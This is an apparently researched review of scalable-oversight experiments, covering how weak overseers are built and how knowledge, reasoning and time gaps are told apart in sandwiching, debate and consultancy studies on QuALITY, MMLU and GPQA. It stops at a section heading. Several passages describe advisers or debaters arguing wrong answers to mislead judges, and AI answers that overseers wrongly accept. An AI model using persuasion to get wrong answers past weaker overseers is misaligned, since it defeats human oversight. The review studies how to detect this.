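# Knowledge, reasoning and time gaps in experiments with weak overseers of AI

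## Missing facts, weaker reasoning and too little time

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Developers train today's language models largely on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training reinforces the answers they rate highly. This works while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. To study what happens when they can't, and what might help them, researchers need an overseer (the person or model that evaluates an AI system's output) who is weaker than the system. There are several ways to create such an overseer, and they don't all produce the same weakness.

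If a reviewer at an online shop approves an AI-written refund program that sometimes pays a customer twice, the record of her approval doesn't show why she missed the fault. She may not have seen the specification, which explains that the program must not retry failed payments because the bank already does. She may have had the specification and a free afternoon, but been unable to follow the algorithm well enough to foresee the double payment. Or she may have been able to find the fault in an hour, but had only four minutes.

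The reviewer without the specification has a *knowledge gap*. She lacks facts that the judged system has, and would judge well if she had them. The reviewer who can't follow the algorithm has a *reasoning gap*. She has the facts and the time but can't draw or check the inferences. The reviewer with four minutes has a *time gap*. She could judge correctly with more time or attention (or, if the overseer is a model, more computation). A remedy for one gap doesn't fix the others. A tool that fetches documents, for example, would help the reviewer who never saw the specification but not the one who can't follow the algorithm.

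### Why the weak overseers are artificial

In 2022, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues wrote in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that scalable oversight was awkward to study because no existing system broadly exceeded human abilities. Another difficulty, which doesn't depend on the date, is that somebody has to know the right answer to score an overseer, and usually nobody does when a task is beyond every human. So experimenters choose a task that somebody can grade, and then find or make an overseer who can't do it alone.

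The experiments use three kinds of substitute overseer: a weaker language model that judges a stronger one, a strong model told to act as if it lacked knowledge it has (*feigned ignorance*), and a capable person with a handicap. To handicap the person, the experimenter hides a text, sets a time limit or asks about a field the person never studied. As early as 2021, a commenter on a forum post about aligning "narrowly superhuman" models suggested taking people who could solve a task and giving them "insufficient time to solve it", or withholding some relevant facts.

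Weaker models are popular for practical reasons. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that an experiment without human participants gives fast results and works with any pair of weak and strong models. They also warn that the errors weak models make today may differ from those humans will make when they try to supervise superhuman models. A weaker model also tends to both know less and reason less well, so when it approves a bad answer, researchers can't tell from the verdict alone which weakness was responsible.

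Some researchers regard that breadth as an advantage. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose judges who score lower than the debating model across standard benchmarks, in preference to judges who differ from it in a single factor, such as privileged information, access to tools or permission to reason step by step. A broad gap probably resembles the one people will face with superhuman AI more closely, but it also prevents researchers from telling which part of the gap caused the judges' errors.

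### The restoration test

One way to measure the effect of each gap is to give the overseer back one missing thing at a time. The accuracy of a judge (an overseer who gives a verdict in an experiment) can be written as A(facts, skill, time), where each argument is 0 when the judge has only what the experiment leaves her and 1 when she has what a fully equipped overseer would have. The handicapped judge's accuracy is A(0, 0, 0), so giving her the facts alone improves accuracy by A(1, 0, 0) − A(0, 0, 0). The same subtraction works for skill and for time.

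In this invented example, a competent reader chooses between two answers to a question about a long technical document, so she would be right 50% of the time by guessing. The experimenter varies the document and the time limit while her skill stays fixed.

| Invented accuracies | Two minutes | Forty minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 55% | 55% |
| With the document | 60% | 85% |

The document alone adds 5 points. Forty minutes alone adds nothing, because without the document the overseer has only the question to look at. Together, the document and the time add 30 points. An experimenter who restored each separately and added up the gains would predict 60%, which is 25 points too low.

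The 30 points also can't be divided into a true share for the document and a true share for time. Restoring the document first adds 5 points and then restoring time adds 25, while restoring time first adds 0 and then restoring the document adds 30. Averaging over the two orders gives the document 17.5 points and time 12.5, which sum to 30, but no reader in the table gained 17.5 points from any change. Since time added nothing alone but 25 points after the document, a null result from restoring one thing is weak evidence that it wasn't missing. Testing every combination of three factors takes eight conditions, which means paying a lot of participants.

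It can also be hard to close one of these gaps without narrowing another. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) built one of their tasks from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and used an expert's explanation of the correct answer as the source text. A judge who reads that explanation gets both the facts and the inferences drawn from them, so any rise in her accuracy should not be attributed to the facts alone.

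Logic puzzles come closer to isolating a reasoning gap. PrOntoQA, another task in the same study, states all its premises in the question, so the judge has nothing to look up. Kenton and colleagues read twelve PrOntoQA debates in which their strongest judge model had picked the wrong side, and traced eleven of the errors to the judge's faulty logic. Often the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use that information.

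Theoretical work sometimes represents knowledge, reasoning and time with a single number. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assigns the judge a capability κ and assumes that accuracy is an increasing function of it, f(κ). This simplification is reasonable for proving results about a protocol, but it treats any two judges who score 55% as identical. One may score 55% because they lack a document and the other because they reason poorly, in which case their scores will differ once both have the document.

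### What time means for a language model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and researchers limit its "time" by capping how many it may write before its verdict. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, tests them with either 10 tokens for a one-word verdict or 8,192 for step-by-step reasoning. Models that always reason before they answer can't work within the shorter limit, because they use up the 10 tokens on reasoning and never reach a verdict.

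The time gap overlaps with the reasoning gap. A model does much of its multi-step inference in the text it writes before answering, so a cap on tokens also limits the inferences it can make. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) tests this in a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by cutting off its reasoning after a set number of tokens. The first 256 tokens brought no significant gain, because the model spent them restating the task. Beyond 512, accuracy rose steadily with the budget, reaching 94.8% at 4,096 tokens on a multiple-choice benchmark, and the gains were mostly on hard questions that take several steps. An observer who saw only the answers could therefore mistake a short token budget for poor reasoning ability.

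An interrupted thought may even be worse than none. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), models forced to answer after 500 tokens of reasoning averaged 65.5%, while a separate model that saw only the question and wrote no reasoning averaged 68.0%. (Since these are different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interruption.)

Extra tokens don't always help, either. When Kenton and colleagues prompted their judges to reason before giving a verdict, accuracy either did not change significantly or fell. They suspected that weak judges were replacing the debaters' better reasoning with their own. A year later, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that models with a built-in reasoning mode judged more accurately than their counterparts without it, and that worked examples and grading rubrics didn't close the gap. Most likely, the later models had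 learned to use the extra tokens and the earlier ones hadn't, though the tasks also differed. If so, the effect of extra tokens depends on the judge's skill, as it depended on access to the document in the invented table.

*PlaylistEval* (2026), which tests models as judges of very long video, found that more reasoning time helped only up to a point. Switching from minimal reasoning to the standard setting raised one judge's score from 51.7% to 59.5%. Going from the low reasoning setting to the high one nearly doubled the text the judge wrote but added only half a point. Sharper images added at most 1.3 points. The difficulty was finding the relevant evidence in the footage, and neither more reasoning nor sharper images solved it.

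A workable rule is to hold the model and its information fixed and raise the budget. Errors that disappear were due to too little time, while any that remain once a larger budget stops helping come from missing facts or weaker reasoning. For human reviewers, "time" has to mean more minutes or hours with the skills they already have, because a reviewer with a free year could take a course in algorithms and close her reasoning gap.

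### Finding an answer and checking one

The reviewer at the online shop may be unable to write the refund program herself and still be able to review it well. People can often check work they could never have produced. A completed sudoku, for example, takes a minute to verify, however long it took to solve.

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, the post that drew the comment about insufficient time, distinguishes finding good answers from checking them. She gives AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, as an example of a system that surpasses humans at both. It makes better moves than the top human players, and probably makes some that those players couldn't reliably recognise as good. She contrasts it with a 2020 project in which researchers used human ratings to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The model's summaries were better than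 those the posts' writers had supplied, but the raters could still evaluate them about as well as the model could.

Burns and colleagues note that scalable oversight methods typically rely on some helpful structure in the problem, such as evaluation being easier than generation. If evaluation is much easier, an overseer can be far less capable than the system and still judge its work adequately. But evaluation isn't always much easier. Burns and colleagues give the example of a million lines of extremely complicated code, where a human can't reliably tell whether the program is safe to run.

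All three gaps, as defined above, are gaps in a judge's ability to check answers. Experimenters nonetheless often show that a judge is weak by having her answer the questions alone, which is closer to measuring her ability to find answers. Scores on the two tasks can differ. *SLMJury*'s judges, for instance, receive the correct answer along with a student's reasoning and only have to decide whether the student reached that answer. A model could do that well on questions it would get wrong unaided.

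### Sandwiching, debate and consultancy

In her post, Cotra also proposed *sandwiching*, the experimental design that much of the field now uses. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then looks for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In one of her examples, people who can't program try to get a coding model to perform as well as it does after training by expert engineers. In another, people who know very little economics or physics oversee a model that answers long questions in those fields. In a third, people who speak only English or only French oversee a translation model, perhaps with just a dictionary. This last group has several gaps at once, because a dictionary gives them the meanings of individual words but not the grammar, and a single page might take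 them all day.

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a procedure and ran the first experiment on it, using time-limited stories and specialised exam questions. Non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well, without any help from experts, including material the experts wrote beforehand. The experts then grade the result. The aim is a method that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt, because no expert will be able to grade the result when the system is superhuman. Where a task has known answers, Bowman and colleagues let the answer key replace the experts, which is cheaper but gives less evidence of how well an expert could have steered the model.

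They describe the non-experts as missing "some crucial skills or knowledge", without specifying which of the two a given experiment removes. Because expert help is banned, a sandwiching experiment by itself never supplies what the non-experts lack. It can show that assistance brought them up to a certain level, but showing what they had been missing takes extra conditions in which they get the document or have no time limit.

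Most of the assistance comes through one of two protocols. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems (or two people) argue for opposing answers before a judge, who reads the exchange and picks a side. Kenton and colleagues' debates ran for three rounds by default. In some, the debaters wrote simultaneously, and in others the second could reply to the first within the round. In other versions of debate, a critic attacks a single proposed answer. Proponents of all these versions hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so that a judge who couldn't find a flaw will recognise it once an opponent points it out. As the PrOntoQA judge showed, a judge can fail to recognise the flaw even then.

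In *consultancy*, one adviser argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions. Usually the experimenter assigns the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues intend this as a worst-case imitation of RLHF, with a persuasive model and no opponent to contradict it, but they concede that it is probably an easy baseline to beat. With two possible answers, a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%. In *open consultancy*, the adviser chooses which answer to defend, so the same judge scores as well as the adviser does.

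*Direct answering*, where the judge answers alone, is a more demanding comparison than consultancy. If debate beats consultancy but not direct answering, the judge would have done as well without the debaters. Some experiments add an *information asymmetry*, meaning that the debaters or advisers see material the judge doesn't. Direct answering can then be run with or without that material, and comparing the two is a restoration test for facts. Kenton and colleagues also wanted other kinds of gaps, so they added tasks with no hidden material.

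To compare methods across tasks, researchers often report the share of a gap that a method closes. Burns and colleagues call it "performance gap recovered", and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it out:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

In the original setting, "weak" is the accuracy of a small model trained on correct labels. "Weak-to-strong" is the accuracy of a large model trained on the small model's labels, including the mistakes, and "strong ceiling" is the accuracy of the same large model trained on correct labels. If these accuracies are 60%, 75% and 90%, the gap recovered is 15/30, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and 1 means it matched the strong ceiling.

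The same ratio works for a judge, with her unaided accuracy at the bottom and her accuracy under the protocol in the middle, but somebody has to choose the ceiling. Suppose a debate raises the accuracy of the reader in the invented table from 55% to 70%. If the ceiling is the 85% she scores with the document and forty minutes, the debate recovers half the gap. If the ceiling is the 60% she scores with the document and two minutes, the debate gains 15 points on a 5-point gap, a recovery of 300%. A gap-recovered figure means little unless we know what the ceiling judge had that the weak one lacked.

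### QuALITY, a shared set of questions

Several of the experiments use the same reading test, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), which has 6,737 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, on 381 English texts. Most of the texts are stories from Project Gutenberg, largely science fiction, and the rest are magazine articles and other nonfiction. Bowman and colleagues describe a typical story as about 5,000 words long and taking 15 to 30 minutes to read. Their word count is slightly high, because the average is 5,159 tokens including punctuation. Oversight experiments often cut the four options to two, the right answer and one wrong one.

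QuALITY appeals to oversight researchers because ordinary readers can answer its questions if they read the text, but mostly can't otherwise. Carro and colleagues observe that researchers use it because it simulates a difference in capability well, even though the reading task isn't particularly complex.

Pang and colleagues also built a time gap into the collection. For each question, five people had 40 seconds with the text, long enough to skim or search for a keyword, and then 5 more seconds to choose an answer. If most of them got it wrong, the question went into the HARD subset, which holds 3,360 questions, almost exactly half. Separate readers without a time limit scored 93.5% on a sample of the whole set (by majority vote of three) and 89.1% on its HARD questions. Both groups had the text, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of time. It doesn't fairly measure how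 much time helps on an average question, because Pang and colleagues selected the HARD questions for being ones that most hurried readers got wrong.

The HARD questions in QuALITY don't seem to demand a different kind of thinking. Untimed readers rated 26.1% of them as needing at least a third of the text, only slightly more than the 21.7% for easy questions. The hurried readers mostly lacked the contents of the story, which makes QuALITY hard to classify under the definitions. A person with 45 seconds and a person who never receives the text are both ignorant of the plot, and may well give the same wrong answers. The hurried reader's ignorance is a time gap because another half hour would remove it, whereas extra time wouldn't help the reader without the text.

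## People given a time limit or questions outside their field

A page number would help a hurried reader who has the story, but not someone who was never given it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) compared giving hurried readers that kind of help with giving them arguments.

### Ninety seconds with a story

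The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had passed a short reading test. Each chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story, one right and one wrong. Judges could study the question for as long as they liked before starting a timer. They then had 90 seconds with the text and, after it disappeared, 30 more seconds to settle on an answer.

Some judges got only the passage, which they could skim or search. Others also got snippets, short quotations that professional writers had chosen to support each answer. Clicking on a snippet took the judge to its place in the story. A third condition added two arguments of up to 500 characters, one for each answer. The writers earned 10 cents when they argued for a right answer and the judge chose it, and 50 cents when they persuaded the judge to choose a wrong one, so they had a strong incentive to mislead.

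Judges did worst with the passage alone and best with the passage and snippets. On the largest group of questions, about half the set, they scored 68.0% with the passage alone, 73.3% with the passage and snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments, compared with 50% for guessing.

Every judge had the whole story in front of her, so the snippets contained nothing that she couldn't have found herself. They saved her the search, and the five points they added are the benefit of narrowing a time gap slightly. The arguments gave her more to read in the same 90 seconds, and half of them defended a wrong answer. In a survey of 91 judges afterwards, those who said they read the snippets had been more accurate than those who didn't, whereas reading or ignoring the arguments made no difference. Nearly a quarter said they had come to mistrust the arguments and stopped using them. (Later researchers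 ran debates with the story hidden from the judge altogether, which makes the debaters her only source for the plot.)

Parrish and colleagues chose some wrong answers because they had fooled earlier readers in a hurry, and others because people who had read the whole story named them as the best decoys. With only the passage, judges scored 70.2% on questions where the wrong answer had fooled only the hurried readers, and 62.5% where it had been named only by people who knew the story. Parrish and colleagues would have expected the reverse and had no compelling explanation. Perhaps rejecting an answer that looks plausible even to someone who knows the story takes some inference, which would mean the judges had a small reasoning gap as well as a lack of time. But the difference shrank to 1.7 points when judges were given snippets, so on those questions they seem to have needed mostly the right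 lines of text.

### Was the clock the real limit?

Most judges submitted an answer before the 90 seconds were up. The median time was 69 seconds with the passage alone, 54 with snippets and 57 with snippets and arguments. Judges with longer average times weren't more accurate, but that comparison is between different people, and it could miss a real benefit of extra time if the slower judges were slow readers who needed it.

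The pay may explain why they stopped early, since judges could earn more by moving on to the next question. A judge earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents if she was right. The researchers estimated that someone who was right 65% of the time and spent 90 seconds on each question made $16.40 an hour. At that rate, spending another 30 seconds on one question cost her about 14 cents in earnings from the next ones. To make up for it, the extra time would need to raise her chance of being right by 34 percentage points, which is more than a judge already at 68% could gain.

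Parrish and colleagues also varied the time limit with a smaller pilot group. They began with 60 seconds, then raised the limit to 90 for half the questions in the next round because several judges felt they hadn't had time to read the arguments. In the last round, they compared 90 seconds with 120. In the main text, they report "virtually no difference" across this range and slightly lower accuracy at 120 seconds than at 90. In the appendix, however, they report small gains from longer limits, largest for judges who had only the passage.

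The judges still had a time gap despite this result. Going from 60 seconds to 120 lets a judge read only another 3% to 7% of a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes. We'd expect accuracy to barely change over that range and to rise a good deal between two and thirty minutes, since untimed readers do far better. The 90-second timer was only part of the reason the judges lacked time. Even without it, the pay would have discouraged them from reading the story.

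The judges also differed a lot from one another. Those who did well with the passage alone tended to do well with the arguments too (a correlation of 0.43). Parrish and colleagues suspect that some people are better at guessing which words to search for, which can save several minutes of reading when time is limited.

### Counter-arguments and a looser limit

The arguments in the first study didn't answer each other, which might have been why they didn't help. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to rebut each of the original arguments and gave the judges more time to read them.

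This time Parrish and colleagues used a pilot to set the time limit. Judges first read the arguments without a time limit or access to the story, then had up to five minutes with the story. The better 16 of the 32 judges spent a median of 73 seconds on the opening arguments, 56 seconds on the counter-arguments and 117 seconds with the story, and three-quarters of them finished with the story within 195 seconds. Parrish and colleagues kept these 16 for the main experiment and allowed them five minutes per judgment, enough for even the slower ones to read everything on the screen except the full story.

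The arguments still didn't help. With the passage and snippets, judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.1%, and otherwise abstained. When they also saw the opening arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4%, and after the counter-arguments they were right 72.2% of the time. When the researchers changed the bonuses so that it paid to abstain unless at least 75% sure, judges made errors about as often with arguments as without. None of the differences due to the arguments was statistically significant.

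If we leave out the abstentions, the judges given no arguments were right about 81% of the time, compared with roughly 73% in the 90-second study. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the longer time limit, because these judges were also the best of a pilot group and could pass on questions they found hard.

Poor writing probably wasn't the problem, since Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, for both right and wrong answers. But they noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, had two defensible answers, one slightly better than the other. More time with the story might not settle those questions.

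### Specialist exams and timed stories

Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment had two tasks, each with a different handicap. One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice exams for school, university and professional students. Participants had no strict time limit but couldn't look anything up, so their handicap was a lack of specialised knowledge. The other task used QuALITY with a limit of five minutes per question. Questions in both tasks had four options. In the assisted condition, participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter language model. For QuALITY, the model had the full story in its context.

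| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published expert estimate | 90.0% | 93.5% |

One person using the model recovered about 55% of the gap between working alone and the expert estimate on MMLU, and about 63% on QuALITY. These percentages are hard to compare because the expert scores were obtained differently. The 90% for MMLU is the benchmark creators' guess at how a committee of specialists would do, while the 93.5% for QuALITY is the measured score of Pang and colleagues' untimed readers, who count as experts only because they had read the story.

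Pooling four unassisted people's answers, weighted by confidence, added 8.8 points on MMLU but only 1.4 on QuALITY, which is another hint that the handicaps differ. One participant may know some law and another some chemistry, so a group can fill in part of each member's knowledge gap. Four people who have each skimmed the same story for five minutes can help one another much less.

Bowman and colleagues used small samples, with five people for each task and 100 questions per condition, and the questions differed between the assisted and unassisted conditions. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which no overseer of a superhuman system could. This feedback doesn't seem to have taught them much, because their accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves. They did the assisted questions first, so any practice effect would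 have made the model look less helpful than it was.

The results exclude one of the five participants on each task. Working alone, the participant excluded from MMLU scored 84% while the other four averaged 57%, and the one excluded from QuALITY scored 89% while the other four averaged 49%. Bowman and colleagues couldn't rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the pair they thought one was "unusually talented" at trivia and the other at speed-reading. They excluded both because a sandwiching experiment needs participants who can't do the task unaided, but acknowledged that doing so makes it harder to notice cases where the model doesn't help. Including them would have raised the unassisted averages to 62.6% on MMLU and 56.7% on QuALITY.

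The trivia expert already knew much of what the exams tested, and the speed-reader could presumably read about 5,000 words in five minutes, so each escaped the handicap that the task imposed. They provided an accidental restoration test, with one person per task. The speed-reader scored within five points of the untimed readers, as we'd expect if the other four lacked little besides time. The trivia expert's score is harder to interpret, because someone who remembers that many facts may also be good at reasoning through exam questions.

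### What the model contributed

The participants' notes suggest that they used the model differently on the two tasks. On QuALITY they asked it for quotations and looked these up in the story, much as Parrish and colleagues' judges used snippets. Even when the model paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive term they could search for. On MMLU they learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning, and they corrected its mistakes. So on MMLU the model mostly supplied facts and the people did much of the reasoning, which fits a knowledge gap.

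QuALITY participants could easily check a quotation in five minutes, but MMLU participants couldn't look anything up, so they had no independent way to check a fact about medicine. This difference showed in how the model's help affected their confidence. The average gap between people's stated confidence and their accuracy fell from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY but rose from 6 to 12 on MMLU. When the four MMLU participants' combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

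In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and suggested that the gain on MMLU may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. A person and a model who know different things can do better this way than either would alone, even if the person never detects a mistake. MMLU participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages than those who answered wrongly, 4.5 on average compared with 5.6. This pattern was stronger in a replication and absent on QuALITY. Hard questions probably also lead people to send more messages, which would produce the same correlation. If the explanation is right, the benefit should shrink as models learn the remaining facts that people know and they don't.

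They then ran an experiment designed to make that strategy useless. They gave 192 people two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language that hardly anyone speaks. Participants scored 55% on their own. After chatting with GPT-3.5 for a median of about seven minutes per question, they scored 71%, below the 75% the model scored alone. A more complete knowledge gap seems to have removed the advantage Bowman and colleagues found, though the model, questions and participants also differed.

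### Twenty minutes with the web

Seven minutes may have been too short, and those participants had only the model to consult. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions in similar fields and then research it online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The freelancers were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also had the model's list of research suggestions. Ten other people who used the web without AI help averaged 73%.

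Laypeople who searched the web for twenty minutes did about as well as those who saw GPT-4's answer and then searched. Searching added roughly 18 points to the 55% that people scored unaided in the first experiment, though the comparison is imprecise because the groups came from different recruitment sites. The ten people who worked without AI scored between 50.0% and 89.6%, and the best two outscored all 106 people in the main experiment. All ten had the same tools and roughly the same time, so the spread must come from something else, such as search skill or persistence.

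Partway through their experiment, Recchia and colleagues began telling later participants that they could exceed 20 minutes and offering them $15 per correct answer. Few took the extra time, so the change didn't really test whether it would have helped. More research can also do harm. After searching, participants were on average more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, apparently because they found support for some of its claims and took that as support for its conclusion. The idea of a time gap depends on people judging better with more time, but someone who spends that time confirming what she already believes may not.

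Expertise had no significant effect either, but the study had little chance of detecting one. Of the 116 people, only 16 had professional experience in medicine and 10 in law, and only 3 had ever learned a constructed language. The statistical model also estimated a single effect for each kind of experience across all four topics, so a nurse's results on Lojban and contract law would have diluted any advantage she had on the surgery questions.

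### Skilled outsiders and GPQA

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, is a much harder test of how far web access can make up for missing knowledge. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions, which were meant to be impossible for outsiders to answer by searching. The outsiders were highly trained, but in a different field. They spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted web access, and got 34% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). People who held or were working towards a PhD in the question's field got 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect.

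Guessing would score 25%, so outsiders with half an hour and web access got less than a quarter of the way from guessing to the specialists' score. There's no score for outsiders without the web, so we can't say how much of their nine-point lead over guessing came from searching. Lack of time alone is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, since the outsiders probably needed years of studying chemistry more than another hour of searching.

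It's less clear whether the remaining shortfall is missing knowledge or weaker reasoning. Even with web access, someone who has never studied organic chemistry may not know which reaction to look up, or may read the right page without noticing that it matters. Poor general reasoning is an unlikely cause, since the outsiders were capable scientists in their own fields. Most likely they lacked the background that specialists build up over years, which includes both facts and familiar ways of combining them. A chemistry degree teaches these together, although the definitions of a knowledge gap and a reasoning gap separate them.

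An experimenter could separate them by giving the outsiders a list of the relevant facts without the argument that connects those facts to the answer. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *SciPredict*. They collected 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, and had specialists list the background knowledge for each one as separate points. Fifteen language models and human experts in the relevant subfields answered the questions with and without these points.

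The background facts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. The models scored between 14% and 26%, so most of their errors remained. But unlike GPQA's questions, some of these may have outcomes that don't follow from anything known in advance. The human experts scored about 20% overall, but about 80% on questions they rated as very predictable without running the experiment and about 5% on those they rated as impossible to predict. Many of the failures may therefore not come from missing background or poor reasoning.

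In another condition, Sehwag and colleagues quizzed each model on the background points and removed the ones it got right. Nearly every model then did worse than with the full list. Models therefore benefited from facts they could already recall, perhaps because the list showed which facts were relevant. Selecting relevant facts is part of reasoning, so a restoration test that supplies a well-chosen list also closes some of the reasoning gap, as the expert explanations did in Kenton and colleagues' GPQA task.

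Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a similar difficulty in mathematics. The organisers designed their competition to test reasoning more than breadth of knowledge, since no mathematician knows every field FrontierMath covers. The participants' backgrounds still mattered, because most came from the Boston area, where few mathematicians specialise in analysis.

AI systems now score far higher than GPQA's outsiders did. On Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that specialists answered correctly and most outsiders didn't, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. An outsider overseeing that model would score best by always agreeing with it. An oversight method tested on these questions could improve on simple agreement by less than four points, unless the experimenter makes the model argue for wrong answers.

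### Time allowed and time used

Time was clearly the immediate limit in *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web research on Korean topics. Native Korean speakers had 30 minutes to find each answer, and in 44 of 60 attempts they used all of it and submitted nothing. They got 9 right (15%), while GPT-5.5 got 26 right on the same items. The answers were on the public web, so the people mainly needed more time or a better idea of where to look. Someone who already had the relevant pages might have checked an answer in a few minutes, so the score measures how well people find answers and is weak evidence of how well they would oversee a system that supplies its evidence.

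People who oversee AI at work more often resemble the crowdworkers who moved on after a minute. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people supervise AI agents, found that participants adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Under time pressure, they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced its output. One participant worried about falling behind others who used AI. Someone in that position has a time gap that no experimenter imposed, and a longer deadline might not close it, because they could spend the extra hours on other work.

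Making checking faster doesn't necessarily make it more accurate either. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built an interface that showed a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. If they had mainly lacked time, we'd expect them to have used the time saved to find more errors, unless they finished sooner instead.

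Some new sandwiching work still treats limited time and limited knowledge as one handicap. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert can't fully specify or check software because of "limited cognitive bandwidth or insufficient software development expertise". A method that helped both users who are short of attention and users who can't read code would be valuable, but averaging their results together wouldn't show whether it helped both groups.

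Published human baselines rarely include enough detail to tell these cases apart. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for models that handle images and text. It found human baselines in 49, and only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, requires developers who include a human baseline to state at least how long people had and what resources they could use. Reporting these details would be a clear improvement, though people don't always use all the time they are allowed. Parrish and colleagues' judges had 90 seconds, and the typical judge stopped after about a minute.

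## Judges who are not shown the source text

When the experimenter withholds the story, the judge sees only the question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters write, while the debaters read the whole story. This creates a knowledge gap, because the judge would probably answer well if she could read the story too. Unlike a hurried reader who has the story, she can't ignore the arguments and search the text herself.

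A judge who hasn't seen the story can't tell a true account of the plot from an invented one. Researchers therefore let debaters use *verified quotations*. Software checks that the quoted words appear in the story and marks them for the judge. She still can't check a debater's claim that the captain sold the ship, but she knows that a marked quotation is in the text.

### Human debaters

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had 19 people debate and judge questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY's HARD subset. Twelve of them were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. In 91% of debates, the judge started out nearly undecided, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

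After the judge stated her starting probabilities, each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge then commented or asked questions, and the first debater replied, followed by the second. These rounds continued until the judge chose to stop. A speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation, so each round could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story.

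Participants earned an hourly wage whatever the outcome, but leaderboards ranked them by score. A judge who ended with probability *p* on the right answer, after choosing to continue *t* times, scored

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

Logarithmic scoring encourages judges to report their true confidence, because a judge who is 70% sure maximises her expected score by reporting 70%. The penalty for continuing a debate discouraged judges from prolonging it until the debaters had quoted most of the story, which would have closed the knowledge gap. The penalty also added a slight time gap. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for the answer they defended.

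For comparison, Michael and colleagues ran consultancies with human consultants. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that each consultancy round could contain as much text as a round of debate.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Consultants defending a wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time. Consultancies also ran longer than debates, averaging 4.0 rounds against 2.7, and revealed more of the story, 5.8% against 3.5%. After the penalty for continuing, consultancy judges scored −1.24 on average, worse than the −1 they would have earned by giving even odds at the start.

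Michael and colleagues then looked for the causes of the wrong verdicts, of which there were about 25 under each protocol. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had made poor use of the evidence. Judges also overlooked a clear argument in 38% of the mistaken debates and stopped after a single round in 25%, so some of their errors came from too little attention, not from the missing story. (A mistake could have several causes.)

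The difference between debate and consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The comparison wasn't fully randomised, because the debates began in February 2023 and Michael and colleagues didn't develop the consultancy baseline until June.

### Model debaters, human and model judges

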